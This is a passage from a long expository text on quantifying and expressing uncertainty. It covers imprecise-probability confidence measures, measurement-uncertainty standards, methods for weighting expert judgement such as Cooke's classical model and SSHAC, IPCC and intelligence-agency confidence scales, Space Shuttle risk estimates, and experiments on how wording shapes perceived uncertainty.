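which shrinks only as 1/√n. The 95% range is three times as wide as Walley's interval after 10 calls, nine times after 100 and 28 times after 1,000.

An engineer could easily misread a report that gives a connection rate of 0.70 and an uncertainty of 0.02 as meaning that the true rate is between 0.69 and 0.71. After 100 calls, the 95% range is about 0.18 wide, and narrowing it to 0.02 would take about 8,000 calls.

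Walley's and Jøsang's figures are correct, but they measure how much the prediction for the next call depends on what the observer assumed before seeing the log, which falls quickly. Both frameworks can also describe uncertainty about the frequency θ. Bernard gives Walley's bounds for θ, which come from the two extreme curves, Beta(k, n − k + s) and Beta(k + s, n − k). After 100 calls, the range from about 0.59 to 0.79 has at least 95% credence on every curve in the model, and it is slightly wider than the range from a flat prior. The Beta curve behind Jøsang's opinion contains the same information, but his u is not a margin of error.

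Wang has the clearest account of what a quantity like u measures. In his reasoning system, NARS, each statement has a *frequency*, the share of the evidence that supports it, and a *confidence*

c = n/(n + k₀)

where k₀ is a constant, usually 1. With k₀ = 1, confidence is 0.909 after 10 calls, 0.990 after 100 and 0.999 after 1,000. The rest, 1 − c, is the width of the interval in which the observed share must lie after k₀ more calls. After 7 successes in 10 calls, one more call will make the share either 7/11 or 8/11, and these are also Dempster's bounds. Walley's bounds with s = 2 are likewise the lowest and highest shares possible after two more calls.

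In Wang's view, high confidence means that new evidence will hardly change the frequency. It doesn't mean that the frequency is close to a true probability, because his system has to work with whatever evidence it gets, and he does not assume there is a fixed probability for the frequency to approach. Confidence therefore measures objectivity in the *stable* sense, not the *matched* sense.

The difference matters when, for example, a software update lowers the true connection rate to 0.5 after the 1,000th call. Confidence in the old figure is still 0.999, but the 95% range from 0.671 to 0.728 no longer contains the true rate. If the next 100 calls connect at the new rate, the observed share falls only from 0.700 to 0.682. The confidence of 0.999 correctly indicated that the figure would change slowly, but that slowness keeps the engineers from noticing that the system has changed.

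## How experts' stated confidence is collected, weighted and checked

*Expert elicitation* is a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from specialists where data are scarce. Engineers sometimes need it to estimate, for example, the probability that a dam unlike any other will fail. Practitioners disagree about how to use the resulting probabilities. Some put them into a model unchanged, while others test the experts first.

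### Opinions copied into a software model

Burgueño, Clarisó and colleagues, in the 2019 workshop paper *Belief Uncertainty in Software Models*, let anyone involved with a system attach a credence to any part of its design. Their example is a hotel with sensors for heat, carbon monoxide and smoke. Bob and Mary are both 95% confident that high readings on all three mean a fire, but they disagree about the rule that calls a room hot above 25 degrees. Mary gives the rule 99%, while Bob, who comes from the south and often finds such rooms pleasant, gives it 50%. These credences may rest entirely on feelings. If nobody comments on a part of the design, the software treats it as certain, with a credence of 1.

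The method never compares the 95% with the hotel's past alarms. There may be nothing to compare Bob's 50% with, since people differ about what counts as hot.

Burgueño, Muñoz and colleagues (2024), in *Dealing with belief uncertainty in domain models*, replaced the single credence with Jøsang's four-part opinion and added ways to combine several people's opinions. In the paper's example, three residents of a house disagree about how far to trust the sensors in a bedroom, where the air conditioning should start if it is too hot or too humid. After the software accounts for their doubts, the probability that the air conditioning should be on is 0.265 for Ada, 0.485 for Bob and 0.571 for Cam, and the combined probability depends on the method used to merge their opinions.

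| Method of combining | Designed for | Combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| Belief constraint | People who will not compromise | 0.309 |
| Cumulative | People with independent evidence | 0.493 |
| Averaging | People with the same evidence, all of whom should count | 0.499 |
| Consensus and compromise | People willing to turn their conflicts into vagueness | 0.503 |
| Weighted | People with the same evidence, where surer opinions count for more | 0.507 |

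The air conditioning starts at 0.5, so it turns on under the last two methods and stays off under the others. Burgueño and colleagues give sensible reasons for considering only those two, since the residents all see the same readings and have to make one decision. But the outcome depends on differences of less than 0.015 between methods, and nobody checks the bedroom's temperature with a better thermometer.

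Burgueño and colleagues call the base rate in each opinion "the objective probability" and the other three parts subjective. In the bedroom example the base rate is 0.579, which comes from the sensor readings and the manufacturer's accuracy figures. In other examples it comes from counting possibilities. When three researchers want to know whether Ziri, Hammad, both or neither ruled a place in medieval North Africa, they give each man a base rate of 0.25. But each man ruled in two of the four cases, so even this reasoning should give 0.5. The error hardly affects the result, because the researchers' opinions leave little belief uncommitted, but it suggests that "objective" is too strong a word for a number that depends on how somebody counts the cases.

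### A judgement entered beside the measurements

The manufacturer of the bedroom sensor states that its temperature readings are accurate to within half a degree. Burgueño and colleagues class this uncertainty as objective because it does not come from anyone's personal impressions. Measurement scientists handle such figures more carefully, using the method set out in the *Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement* (GUM), which international bodies published in 1993.

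The GUM has two ways to evaluate a source of uncertainty. A *Type A* evaluation uses statistics on repeated readings. A *Type B* evaluation uses anything else, including a manufacturer's specification, a calibration certificate or a scientist's experience. It starts from an assumed probability distribution, which represents a degree of belief. Both types produce a standard deviation, called a standard uncertainty, and the user combines them with one formula:

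u = √(u_A² + u_B²)

Suppose somebody takes four readings in the bedroom: 25.0, 25.2, 25.2 and 25.4 degrees. Their standard deviation is 0.16, and dividing it by √4 gives a Type A uncertainty of 0.08. The person might also assume that the sensor's error is equally likely to be anywhere between −0.5 and +0.5 degrees, which gives a Type B uncertainty of 0.5/√3, or 0.29. The combined uncertainty is 0.30. After 10,000 readings the Type A part would be about 0.002 and the total would still be 0.29, because repeated readings cannot reveal an error that they all share.

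Under the GUM, the two types differ only in how the uncertainty is evaluated, and the uncertainty itself is of the same nature in both. In the work that extended SysML, "subjective" meant based on judgement without data. By that definition, replacing a specification with repeated readings would make an uncertainty objective, whereas under the GUM it would change only the method of evaluation.

A judgement can reasonably be put on a par with statistics from a few readings, which are not very reliable either. With ten readings, the calculated uncertainty is itself uncertain by about 24%, and with four by about 42%. An experienced technician's judgement could easily be as reliable. However, the formula does not distinguish good judgements from poor ones. Laboratories guard against this by calibrating instruments against better ones, but calibration checks the sensor, not the person who assumed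 the distribution.

### The expert as an instrument

An expert can be consistently too confident, just as a thermometer can consistently read half a degree too high. In 1974, the decision analyst Peter Morris proposed that a decision maker should treat an expert's opinion as data. She estimates how likely the expert was to state a given probability if the event will happen, and how likely if it won't, then uses Bayes' rule to update her own probability rather than adopting the expert's.

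Suppose a manager has a credence of 1/2 that a pump will fail this year, and an expert tells her that the probability is 70%. From past dealings, she thinks the expert says "70%" about 30% of pumps that go on to fail and 20% of pumps that do not. Her new credence is

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5) = 0.6

She would reach 0.7 only if she thought the expert's "70%" was 7/3 times as likely before a failure as otherwise.

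A second expert also says 70%. If the two are equally reliable and reason independently, the manager's credence should rise from 0.6 to 0.69, but if the second is repeating the first, it should stay at 0.6. Most real pairs of experts are somewhere in between, because specialists read the same journals and often trained with the same people, so the manager also has to judge how much the two have in common.

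This is the most principled treatment for somebody who has a single decision to make, but it is difficult to find a basis for the 30% and 20%. If the manager has records of the expert's earlier forecasts, that evidence helps determine how much she trusts the expert. If she doesn't, she has replaced the expert's opinion about pumps with her own opinion about the expert, and a second manager could reasonably reach a different answer.

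### A range that stands for a profession

Regulators cannot leave that choice to one manager. In the 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute, an organisation funded by electricity companies, each used panels of experts to estimate earthquake hazards at nuclear plants in the eastern and central United States. Their average estimates for the same sites differed greatly, and the Livermore average depended heavily on one of its five ground-motion experts.

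The Senior Seismic Hazard Analysis Committee (SSHAC) reported in 1997 on how to avoid a repeat. Its central idea was that a study should represent "the center, the body, and the range" of the interpretations that the informed technical community would hold if its members did the study themselves. The committee set out four levels of effort, ranging from a small team reviewing the literature to a facilitator leading a panel through a series of workshops that can take years. Experts in these workshops have two roles. As proponents, they argue for a particular model, such as one of how shaking fades with distance. As evaluators, they set aside their preferred model and weigh every model that informed colleagues take seriously. If this goes well, the facilitator can give the evaluators equal weight, because each is trying to describe the same range.

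The result is objective, if at all, in the *agreed* sense, and the agreement is unusual because people agree about how much their profession disagrees. An outsider can check whether the panel left out a respectable model. The hazard itself is harder to check, because nuclear regulators care about shaking so strong that it happens at a site less than once in 10,000 years, and a century of records from that site has at most a 1% chance of including such an event. In 2012 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission changed the aim from representing the views of the community to representing "technically defensible" interpretations. This avoids having to guess what absent colleagues would think, but somebody still has to decide which interpretations are defensible.

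Meetings are worth holding because exchanging only numbers can waste evidence. Osipov and Osipov (2026), in *Collective Intelligence in Science*, imagine that exactly one of three hypotheses, H, A and B, is true, and that everyone starts with a credence of 1/3 in each. One expert then learns that A is false, and another learns that B is false. They could prove H by pooling what they learned, but each reports a credence of 1/2 in it.

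The experts' final confidence in H depends on what each believes about the other's evidence. If both know that they have ruled out different possibilities, each can infer that H is certain. If both wrongly think they have ruled out the same possibility, they see that they agree and stay at 1/2. If they are unsure how far their evidence overlaps, and treat every degree of overlap as equally likely, they settle at about 0.69. They agree completely in all three cases, but they make full use of the evidence only in the first.

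Osipov and Osipov propose a market with a chat room, in which experts bet on H with play money and explain their reasons. At the end, a random draw decides whether the bets on H pay out, with a probability equal to the final price, so the organisers can reward the traders without learning whether H is true. They prove that such a market can reach a state in which experts do best by sharing what they know. This solves the problem of hidden evidence if experts behave as the model assumes, but it does not test the evidence they share.

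### Questions with known answers

Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed a method in the late 1980s that tests experts. He called it the *classical model* because it treats each expert as a hypothesis that classical statistics can reject. Analysts have used it to assess nuclear safety and food poisoning and, from 1995 to 2018, to inform decisions during the eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat.

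The experts answer the study's questions and perhaps ten *calibration questions* from their own field, whose answers the analysts already know or soon will. For each quantity, an expert gives three values. The true value should have a 5% chance of being below the lowest, a 50% chance of being below the middle one and a 95% chance of being below the highest. These values divide the possible answers into four bins with probabilities p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

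The calibration score, also called statistical accuracy, compares p with s, the shares of true values that fell into each bin over N questions. The method first calculates

I(s, p) = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

I(s, p) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an expert's probabilities are right and the answers are independent, 2N · I(s, p) approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom. The score is the probability that a value drawn from this distribution is at least as large as the expert's result. A low score means that an expert with correct probabilities would rarely do this badly by chance.

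An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so there is also an information score, which rewards narrow ones. For each question it is

Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the share of the plausible scale that the expert's ith bin takes up. The score for a whole set of questions is the average. An expert's weight is the product of the calibration and information scores, or zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

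In the table, three invented experts each answer ten questions on a scale from 0 to 100. For simplicity, each expert gives a middle value of 50 and ranges of the same width for every question.

| Expert | True values in the four bins | Calibration score | 90% range | Information score | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 20 to 80 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Bold | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 0.10 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.12 |
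| Reckless | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.002 | 40 to 60 | 1.15 | 0.002 |

With a cut-off of 0.05, the cautious expert gets 62% of the weight, the bold expert 38% and the reckless expert none. Calibration affects the weights most because its scores can differ by factors of hundreds, while information scores vary much less. The bold expert gets 38% despite missing four times out of ten with 90% ranges. A well-calibrated expert would miss that often only about once in 80 such tests, but the four-bin score is less strict with so few questions.

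Real experts are often closer to the reckless one. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) covers all 49 studies done with the method since 2006, which included 530 experts and 580 calibration questions. About three quarters of the experts had calibration scores below 5%, even though their credentials had earned them a place on a panel.

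### Do performance weights beat equal weights?

The obvious alternative is to weight all the experts equally. To compare the two methods fairly, Cooke and colleagues calculated the weights from 80% of a study's calibration questions and tested the combined distribution on the remaining 20%. They averaged the results over every possible split, of which there are 45 for a study with ten questions.

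Performance weights gave the higher product of calibration and information in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the probability of a result this lopsided would be about two in ten million. The typical product was 1.63 times as high with performance weights. This ratio was 2.0 in studies where all the weight went to the single best expert and 1.4 in the others.

The mean calibration score on the held-back questions was 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, where a perfectly calibrated source would average 0.5. Performance weighting still scored higher overall because its distributions were much narrower. A user who fears surprises, such as a dam regulator, might reasonably prefer the wider distributions that equal weighting gives.

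Early critics doubted that performance weights would keep their advantage in a fair test. In 2008 the decision analyst Robert Clemen left out one question at a time in 14 studies, and performance weights did better in only nine, a result that would happen by chance about one time in five. Cooke replied that this procedure is biased, because leaving out a question that an expert got badly wrong raises that expert's weight, and the combined distribution then relies more on the expert for the omitted question. Later work held back several questions at once, and Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents the results for 62 studies as conclusive evidence for performance weights.

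In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, a 2015 article, the psychologists Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe argue that weighting experts unequally is unlikely to bring much benefit because a valid measure of expertise is so hard to construct. An expert could be good at stating ranges for quantities already measured but have no special insight into the panel's actual question.

Cooke and colleagues answered part of this objection by testing whether the differences between experts are real. If the differences were due to tiredness or an unlucky choice of questions, shuffling the answers among a panel's members should produce differences just as large. They shuffled each panel's answers 1,000 times. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average calibration score was higher than in 95% of its shuffled versions, while luck would produce two or three such studies. They estimate that the differences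 are noise in about a fifth of the studies.

Some experts are therefore better than others at stating uncertainty, at least across one set of questions on one occasion. Cooke invented the method that these tests favour, but the data are public, and the result is too large to attribute to chance. Shuffling cannot test whether the skill carries over to other questions, which is part of Bolger and Rowe's objection.

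The same data are a strong argument against asking experts only for a best guess. In one study, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The true number was 200. A few very high guesses pulled the average of the experts' medians up to 533, while the median of their combined distribution was close to 200. Across all the studies, the typical error from averaging medians was 1.46 times the error from combining whole distributions with equal weights, and 1.65 times the error with performance weights. Cooke and colleagues describe these as improvements of 46% and 65%, but combining distributions reduced the error by about 32% and 39%.

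Averaging the ends of experts' ranges can be worse than combining their distributions. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, the average is 5 to 6, a narrow range that both consider unlikely. Combining the distributions spreads the probability over both ranges, which at least shows that the experts disagree.

Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, also reports that adding experts can make forecasts worse. The errors in single-number forecasts are so heavy-tailed that extreme guesses keep the average from settling as more experts are added. Larger and more varied panels do help when experts give probability distributions.

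### Why agencies report likelihood and confidence separately

None of these scores is available for many findings in climate science, where groups of experts have to judge published work for a report. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses this research, asks its authors for two separate judgements.

*Likelihood* expresses a probability in words. On the IPCC's scale, "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. *Confidence* rates the support for a finding on five levels, from "very low" to "very high", based on the type, amount, quality and consistency of the evidence and on how far experts agree. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) set out these rules in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* and state that confidence should not be interpreted as a probability.

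An earlier version of the rules, from 2005, expressed confidence in numbers, so that "medium confidence" meant about a 5 in 10 chance of being correct. This made it hard to tell whether scientists had excellent evidence that something would happen half the time or so little evidence that they couldn't favour either answer. The two people who had tossed the unfamiliar coin differed in the same way. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore dropped the numbers for confidence and forbade report authors to use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge.

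Which of the two scales authors use depends on what they know. If they can give a probability, their confidence should be high or very high, and they need not state that confidence. If they know only the direction of an effect, they state a level of confidence without a probability. For poorly understood processes, they describe only the evidence and the level of agreement. Mastrandrea and colleagues also warn that groups tend to converge on a view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that each author write down an estimate before discussion starts.

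Authors don't always follow this. In its 2021 report on the physical science, the IPCC assessed how much the Earth would eventually warm if the amount of carbon dioxide in the air doubled. It gave a "very likely" range from 2°C, with high confidence, to 5°C, with medium confidence. Under the 2010 rules, a range whose upper end has only medium confidence should not have a likelihood attached. The departure is informative, though, because the evidence against very low values was stronger than the evidence against very high ones.

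Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both* that the rules have not changed since 2010, despite complaints about inconsistent use and unclear distinctions between the scales. The IPCC is still using them for its seventh round of reports. The IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for workshops that February, cites the 2010 note as the source of its confidence statements.

American intelligence agencies also keep likelihood and confidence apart. They follow *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees them. According to ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards*, the director approved the standards again in June 2023. The directive has its own scale, on which "likely" means 55% to 80%, and it forbids analysts to put a likelihood and a level of confidence in the same sentence.

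The ban on stating a likelihood and a confidence level in the same sentence addresses a problem reported in a study from the National Intelligence University, which trains American intelligence staff: such sentences confused senior officials. Agencies set confidence mainly by the quality of their sources, and some also consider how many assumptions the analysts made and whether somebody might be trying to deceive them. An official should probably act differently on a 70% likelihood based on one informant than on a 70% likelihood based on intercepted orders. The Defense Intelligence Agency adopted numerical probabilities in 1976 but, according to Cooke and colleagues, dropped them within a few years because nobody had validated them.

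The decision theorist Brian Hill argues that the stakes of a decision determine how much confidence it needs. He represents a person's beliefs as a set of nested probability ranges instead of a single probability, with more confidence attached to the wider ranges. The higher the stakes, the wider the range that should guide a decision-maker such as an official. In one version of the rule, the decision-maker judges each option by the probability in that range least favourable to it, then picks the option with the best expected result.

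Suppose an engineer has low confidence that the probability of a flood in the next decade is between 4% and 6%, and high confidence that it is between 1% and 20%. A barrier for a garden shed costs 150 dollars and would prevent 2,000 dollars of damage. Little is at stake, so the engineer uses the narrow range. The highest expected loss is 6% of 2,000 dollars, or 120 dollars, so the barrier is not worth buying. A barrier for a hospital costs 1.5 million dollars and would prevent 20 million dollars of damage. Much more is at stake, so the engineer uses the wide range. The highest expected loss is now 20% of 20 million dollars, or 4 million dollars, so the barrier is worth building. With a single probability of 5%, the engineer would reject both barriers, because each costs 7.5% of the damage it would prevent.

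Hill's account explains why a report should state confidence and probability separately. Scientists do not know what each reader has at stake, and a report that merged the two would decide for every reader how much confidence is enough. The drawback is that somebody must decide how much confidence a hospital requires, and the account leaves that to the people responsible. A critic could also say that always planning for the worst probability in a wide range is too cautious, since nearly every large project looks like a disaster under some range.

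Helgeson, Bradley and Hill built a mathematical model of this kind for the IPCC's two scales. *The IPCC Uncertainty Framework* argues that the IPCC could not adopt this model coherently and that trying to might mislead readers. One practical obstacle is that the model works best with several ranges for the same quantity, each with its own confidence level, while IPCC authors usually publish one.

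### Two losses in 135 flights

The Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The accident was a test of experts' estimates of the Shuttle's risk. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated, and he discussed these estimates in an appendix to its report. Engineers who worked on the Shuttle put the probability of losing one at about 1 in 100 per flight, while NASA's managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

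A safety officer had studied nearly 2,900 flights of earlier rockets and found that 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Feynman thought a failure rate of 1 in 50 was fairer for mature designs, and that special care could bring it below 1 in 100. NASA officials replied that those rockets carried no people, and that because the Shuttle did, its probability of success was necessarily close to 1. They based this on how much NASA cared rather than on how rockets had performed.

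The Shuttle's record before the accident could not have settled the dispute. All of the first 24 flights came back, which was almost certain if the managers were right and had a probability of 79% if the engineers were right. The record therefore favoured the managers by a factor of only 1.27, though it probably felt like much stronger evidence.

The Shuttle flew 135 times by 2011, and NASA lost two of those flights, Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia. At the managers' risk of 1 in 100,000 per flight, the probability of two or more losses is about one in a million. At the engineers' 1 in 100, it is 39%. Exactly two losses are about 260,000 times more probable under the engineers' figure than under the managers'. This does not show that 1 in 100 is precisely right, because the record is compatible with any constant risk between about 1 in 550 and 1 in 19.

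Near the end of the programme, NASA analysts recalculated the risk of past flights using what engineers had since learned. They estimated about 1 in 10 for the early flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. By these estimates, the engineers of 1986 were far closer than the managers but still too optimistic by a factor of ten about the flights they were discussing. At a risk of 1 in 10, the first 24 flights had only an 8% chance of all succeeding, so either NASA was lucky or the recalculation is somewhat pessimistic. The recalculation is also not an independent check, because the analysts knew about both accidents.

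The risk fell mainly in steps, after each accident had shown engineers what to fix. They used the evidence to change the vehicle, so it affected the risk itself as well as people's credences. A credence that matched the risk in 1985 would have been badly wrong by 2010, and the overall frequency of 1 in 68 does not describe the risk at either time.

### From scored questions to unscored ones

The questions that matter most to a panel are usually ones that nobody can score. Unless somebody judges the calibration questions to be similar to these, an expert's good record on them is not evidence that the expert's other answers are reliable. That judgement is close to the one of exchangeability in de Finetti's theorem, and it cannot be derived from the scores. It is fairly safe when a volcanologist's calibration questions are about past eruptions of the same volcano, but much less safe when the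 calibration questions are about last year's measurements and the unscored question is about the year 2100.

Luck can also affect a score based on ten questions. An expert whose 90% ranges contain the truth 70% of the time has a 15% chance that at least nine of ten ranges will contain it. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 calibration questions, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights from each of the 560 possible sets of 13 questions. Eight experts received some weight from at least one set, and seven of them had weights that ranged from 0 to 1 depending on the set. Cooke and colleagues wrote that cross-validation supports the method of weighting by performance, not any specific combination of experts.

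Scores also provide little evidence of how well experts judge rare events. An expert can state 5% and 95% limits perfectly and still have no idea whether a disaster has a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000. Checking such a risk directly takes an enormous record. NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss, or some 820 years of daily flights, to rule out a risk above 1 in 100,000 with 95% confidence.

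A poor calibration record is more informative than a good one. Foster and Vohra showed that a forecaster can pass some calibration tests without knowing anything about the subject, and a good score on ten questions may be luck. But an expert whose 90% ranges miss the true value on six of ten questions has almost certainly stated too much confidence on them, and an analyst would need a specific reason to expect better on questions whose answers nobody can check.

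## Experiments on how people express and hear uncertainty

Expert panels can follow written rules for stating how sure they are, but most people have only ordinary language. Psychologists have tested whether ordinary language separates a speaker's own uncertainty from uncertainty in the world.

### "The probability" and "my probability"

In *Variants of Uncertainty*, a 1981 report that became a journal article the next year, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky observed that people attribute the uncertainty of a coin toss or a football match to the world, but attribute doubt about the spelling of a name to themselves. They suggested testing for this difference by checking whether "the probability" sounds natural. It sounds natural to ask for the best estimate of *the* probability that a government will fall within a year, but odd to ask for the best estimate of the probability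 that the Nile is the world's largest river, because the answer is public and only the speaker's ignorance is in question. In that case people should say "my probability".

The test has exceptions, as Kahneman and Tversky admitted. People talk about "the probability" that Marlowe wrote *Hamlet*, though nobody thinks its authorship was a matter of chance. The phrase makes sense because there is public evidence on the question that doesn't settle it. So in ordinary speech, "the probability" can refer either to a tendency in the world or to a reasonable reading of shared evidence. This is roughly the difference between chance and Carnap's degree of confirmation.

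Kahneman and Tversky relied on what sounds natural to readers and ran no experiment on the question.

### "70% sure" and "a 70% chance"

Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*, ran six studies on a related contrast. They expected people to say "I am 70% sure" about things they regard as knowable and "I think there is a 70% chance" about things they regard as random. Both sentences are explicitly about the speaker's own opinion, so the comparison is between "sure" and "chance", not between opinion and fact.

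They first collected 965 expressions of uncertainty from two years of the *New York Times*. Speakers used words like "chance" and "likely", rather than "sure" and "confident", for 71% of future events but only 45% of past ones. The same words appeared in 94% of predictions based on calculation or logic, and in 51% of those based on intuition or no stated source. The speakers did not know anyone would study their statements, but two judges had to classify each one, and they initially agreed on 78% of their codes.

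The other studies measured how people see an event with the *Epistemic-Aleatory Rating Scale*, which Fox, Ülkümen and three colleagues had developed. People rate ten statements from 1 to 7. Some concern knowability, such as that the event "is in principle knowable in advance", and others concern randomness, such as that it "has an element of randomness". The two sets are scored separately because an event like a football match can seem partly knowable and partly random. The scale measures opinions about an event, so a high knowability score does not show that anyone could have predicted it.

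In the second study, 154 students each considered ten events, such as whether they would earn a certain grade average. For each event, they chose the more natural of the two sentences and filled in the percentage. They chose "sure" about three percentage points more often for each extra point of rated knowability, and about two percentage points less often for each extra point of rated randomness. These effects are small. The percentages students filled in averaged 75% with "sure" and 53% with "chance", so the choice of word also partly reflects how likely the speaker thinks the event is.

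Listeners notice the difference too. Another 128 students read pairs of statements such as Colin's "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament" and Shane's "I think there is a 70% chance". They decided which speaker was thinking of his own skill and which was thinking of the skill of everyone in the tournament. The main analysis covered the 105 students who always matched the two reasons to different speakers. On average, they made the predicted match on 7.8 of ten items, compared with the five expected from guessing.

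The results so far show only that people's words and their views of uncertainty are correlated. To test whether the words affect the views, Ülkümen and colleagues asked 374 online participants to complete sentences beginning "I am 60% sure that" or "I think there is a 60% chance that". The "sure" opening led people to write about events that they, and two judges who had not seen the openings, rated as more knowable.

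The last study shows that wording can change how people use evidence. Its 299 students judged whether a friend, Tom, had worn a cap to yesterday's lecture. They were told how clearly they remembered seeing the cap and how often Tom wears one. Some completed "I am __% sure" and others "I'd say there is a __% chance". The average answers were about the same, but the "sure" group gave more weight to the memory and the "chance" group gave more weight to Tom's habits. Each shift accounted for only 3% or 4% of the variation in answers.

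People who elicit probabilities from experts should care how they ask, because the question may affect which evidence the expert consults. Kahneman and Tversky described a team writing a school textbook whose members estimated that they would finish in 18 months to three years. The leader then asked one of them, an expert on curricula, how similar teams had fared. Most had never finished, and the rest had taken five to nine years. The expert already knew this when the team made its estimates but had not used it.

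### "I am certain" and "It is certain"

In 2016, Erik Løhre and Karl Halvor Teigen compared personal statements such as "I am 70% certain" with impersonal ones such as "It is 70% certain" and "There is a 70% probability". According to Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, Løhre and Teigen's five studies suggest that listeners find the impersonal forms more objective and reliable. The personal forms reveal more about the speaker's own views and make the speaker more accountable.

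Fox and Ülkümen pointed out that some of these studies changed both the pronoun and the word for uncertainty, as in going from "I am certain" to "There is a probability". They therefore asked 192 online participants to rate eight sentences that covered every combination of the two, each giving an 80% forecast of rain tomorrow. A rating of 1 meant the speaker's own opinion and 4 meant "objective facts, computation, and/or consensus".

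| Wording | Personal ("I am", "I think", "I'd say") | Impersonal ("It is", "There is") |
|---|---|---|
| 80% certain | 2.22 | 3.04 |
| 80% sure | 2.08 | 2.89 |
| 80% probability | 2.01 | 3.12 |
| 80% chance | 1.81 | 3.01 |

The impersonal forms scored about one point higher on average, a large difference on a four-point scale. Using "chance" and "probability" instead of "sure" and "certain" made no reliable difference to how objective the sentence sounded. Participants thought speakers who used "chance" or "probability" were reasoning slightly more from similar days in the past, but the effect was only 0.13 of a point. Fox and Ülkümen conclude that the two changes of wording affect separate judgements, though only the effect of impersonal wording has strong evidence behind it.

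Every participant saw all eight sentences and rated how objective each one was, so the contrast was hard to miss. Someone who hears one forecast on the radio may not notice its pronoun. The top of the scale also combines facts with consensus, so the ratings can't show whether people took "There is an 80% chance" to mean that the number matched something in the world or that forecasters agreed on it.

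In an experiment with 259 participants, Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accept uncertainty about the outcome of a decision more readily when the decision-maker says "It is uncertain" than "I am uncertain". They also found that "I am uncertain" is acceptable as a reason to put off a decision and gather more information, which makes sense because more information can reduce ignorance. Løhre and Teigen (2023) suggest that people may view "I am uncertain" more negatively because it signals a lack of knowledge or a low degree of belief.

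Wording also affects who gets credit once the outcome is known. In a retrospective on his research, Teigen (2025) describes an early experiment with two forecasts about the price of oil. One forecaster called a rise "possible" and the other called it "not quite certain". "Possible" expresses a lower probability, but when people had to imagine that the price did rise, two thirds said that the forecaster who used it had been more right. "Possible" leads people to think of reasons for a rise, while "not quite certain" leads them to think of reasons against it.

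### More extreme numbers for knowable events

If people use different words for knowable and random events, they may also give them different probabilities. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, tested whether people give probabilities closer to 0 or 100% when they think an event is knowable.

In the first of their four main studies, 150 college basketball fans gave probabilities for 28 tournament games and rated on the scale how knowable some of the results were. Their probabilities were 3.7 percentage points further from 50% for each extra point of knowability. In the second, 205 online participants gave probabilities for questions on twelve subjects. They gave 0 or 100% in 43% of the answers about whether the Atlantic is larger than the Indian Ocean, and in none of the answers about an upcoming football game.

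Some subjects simply have easier questions, so Tannenbaum and colleagues separated the evidence from the probability that people drew from it. Participants rated the strength of each side, for example how warm each of two cities is. The model is

odds that A beats B = (strength of A / strength of B)^k

where k measures how far a person trusts the difference in strength. If k is 0, the odds are always even. As k rises, the same difference produces a more extreme probability.

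In the third study, 199 people judged which of two cities had the higher temperature, either on average over the past year or on one arbitrary day. The average value of k was 2.17 for the year and 1.53 for the day. This makes sense because a yearly average is easier to predict from a city's general warmth than a single day's temperature is.

The fourth study tried to change only the participants' frame of mind. One hundred students predicted a series of Xs and Os. Half were told that the series had a pattern, and half that the order was random. They then estimated the probability that one city would be hotter than another on the next 1 July. The students told to expect a pattern had a k of 1.44, and the others had a k of 0.97. For a city rated twice as warm as the other, these values imply probabilities of 73% and 66% that it would be hotter.

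This is the most interesting result because both groups had the same evidence about the cities, but it is also the weakest. The pattern seekers' probabilities were only 2.9 points further from 50% on average, about 1.8 standard errors, and they did not reliably rate the temperatures as more knowable than the other group did. The priming may have worked in some other way, or hardly at all.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also checked whether the more extreme answers were more accurate. They divided the Brier score, for which lower is better, into three parts:

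Brier score = V + C − R

V depends on how varied the outcomes are, and the forecaster can't change it. C is the calibration error, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and the share of events that happened. R is *resolution*, or how well the forecasts separate more frequent events from less frequent ones.

In the three studies where accuracy could be checked, people who saw events as more knowable had worse calibration and better resolution. These effects roughly cancelled out, so the overall score did not reliably change, and neither did the share of questions on which people favoured the right answer. Part of the gain in resolution may come from grouping probabilities into ten-point bins. Someone who makes estimates of 52% and 58% more extreme, at 54% and 66%, moves them into separate bins without learning anything new.

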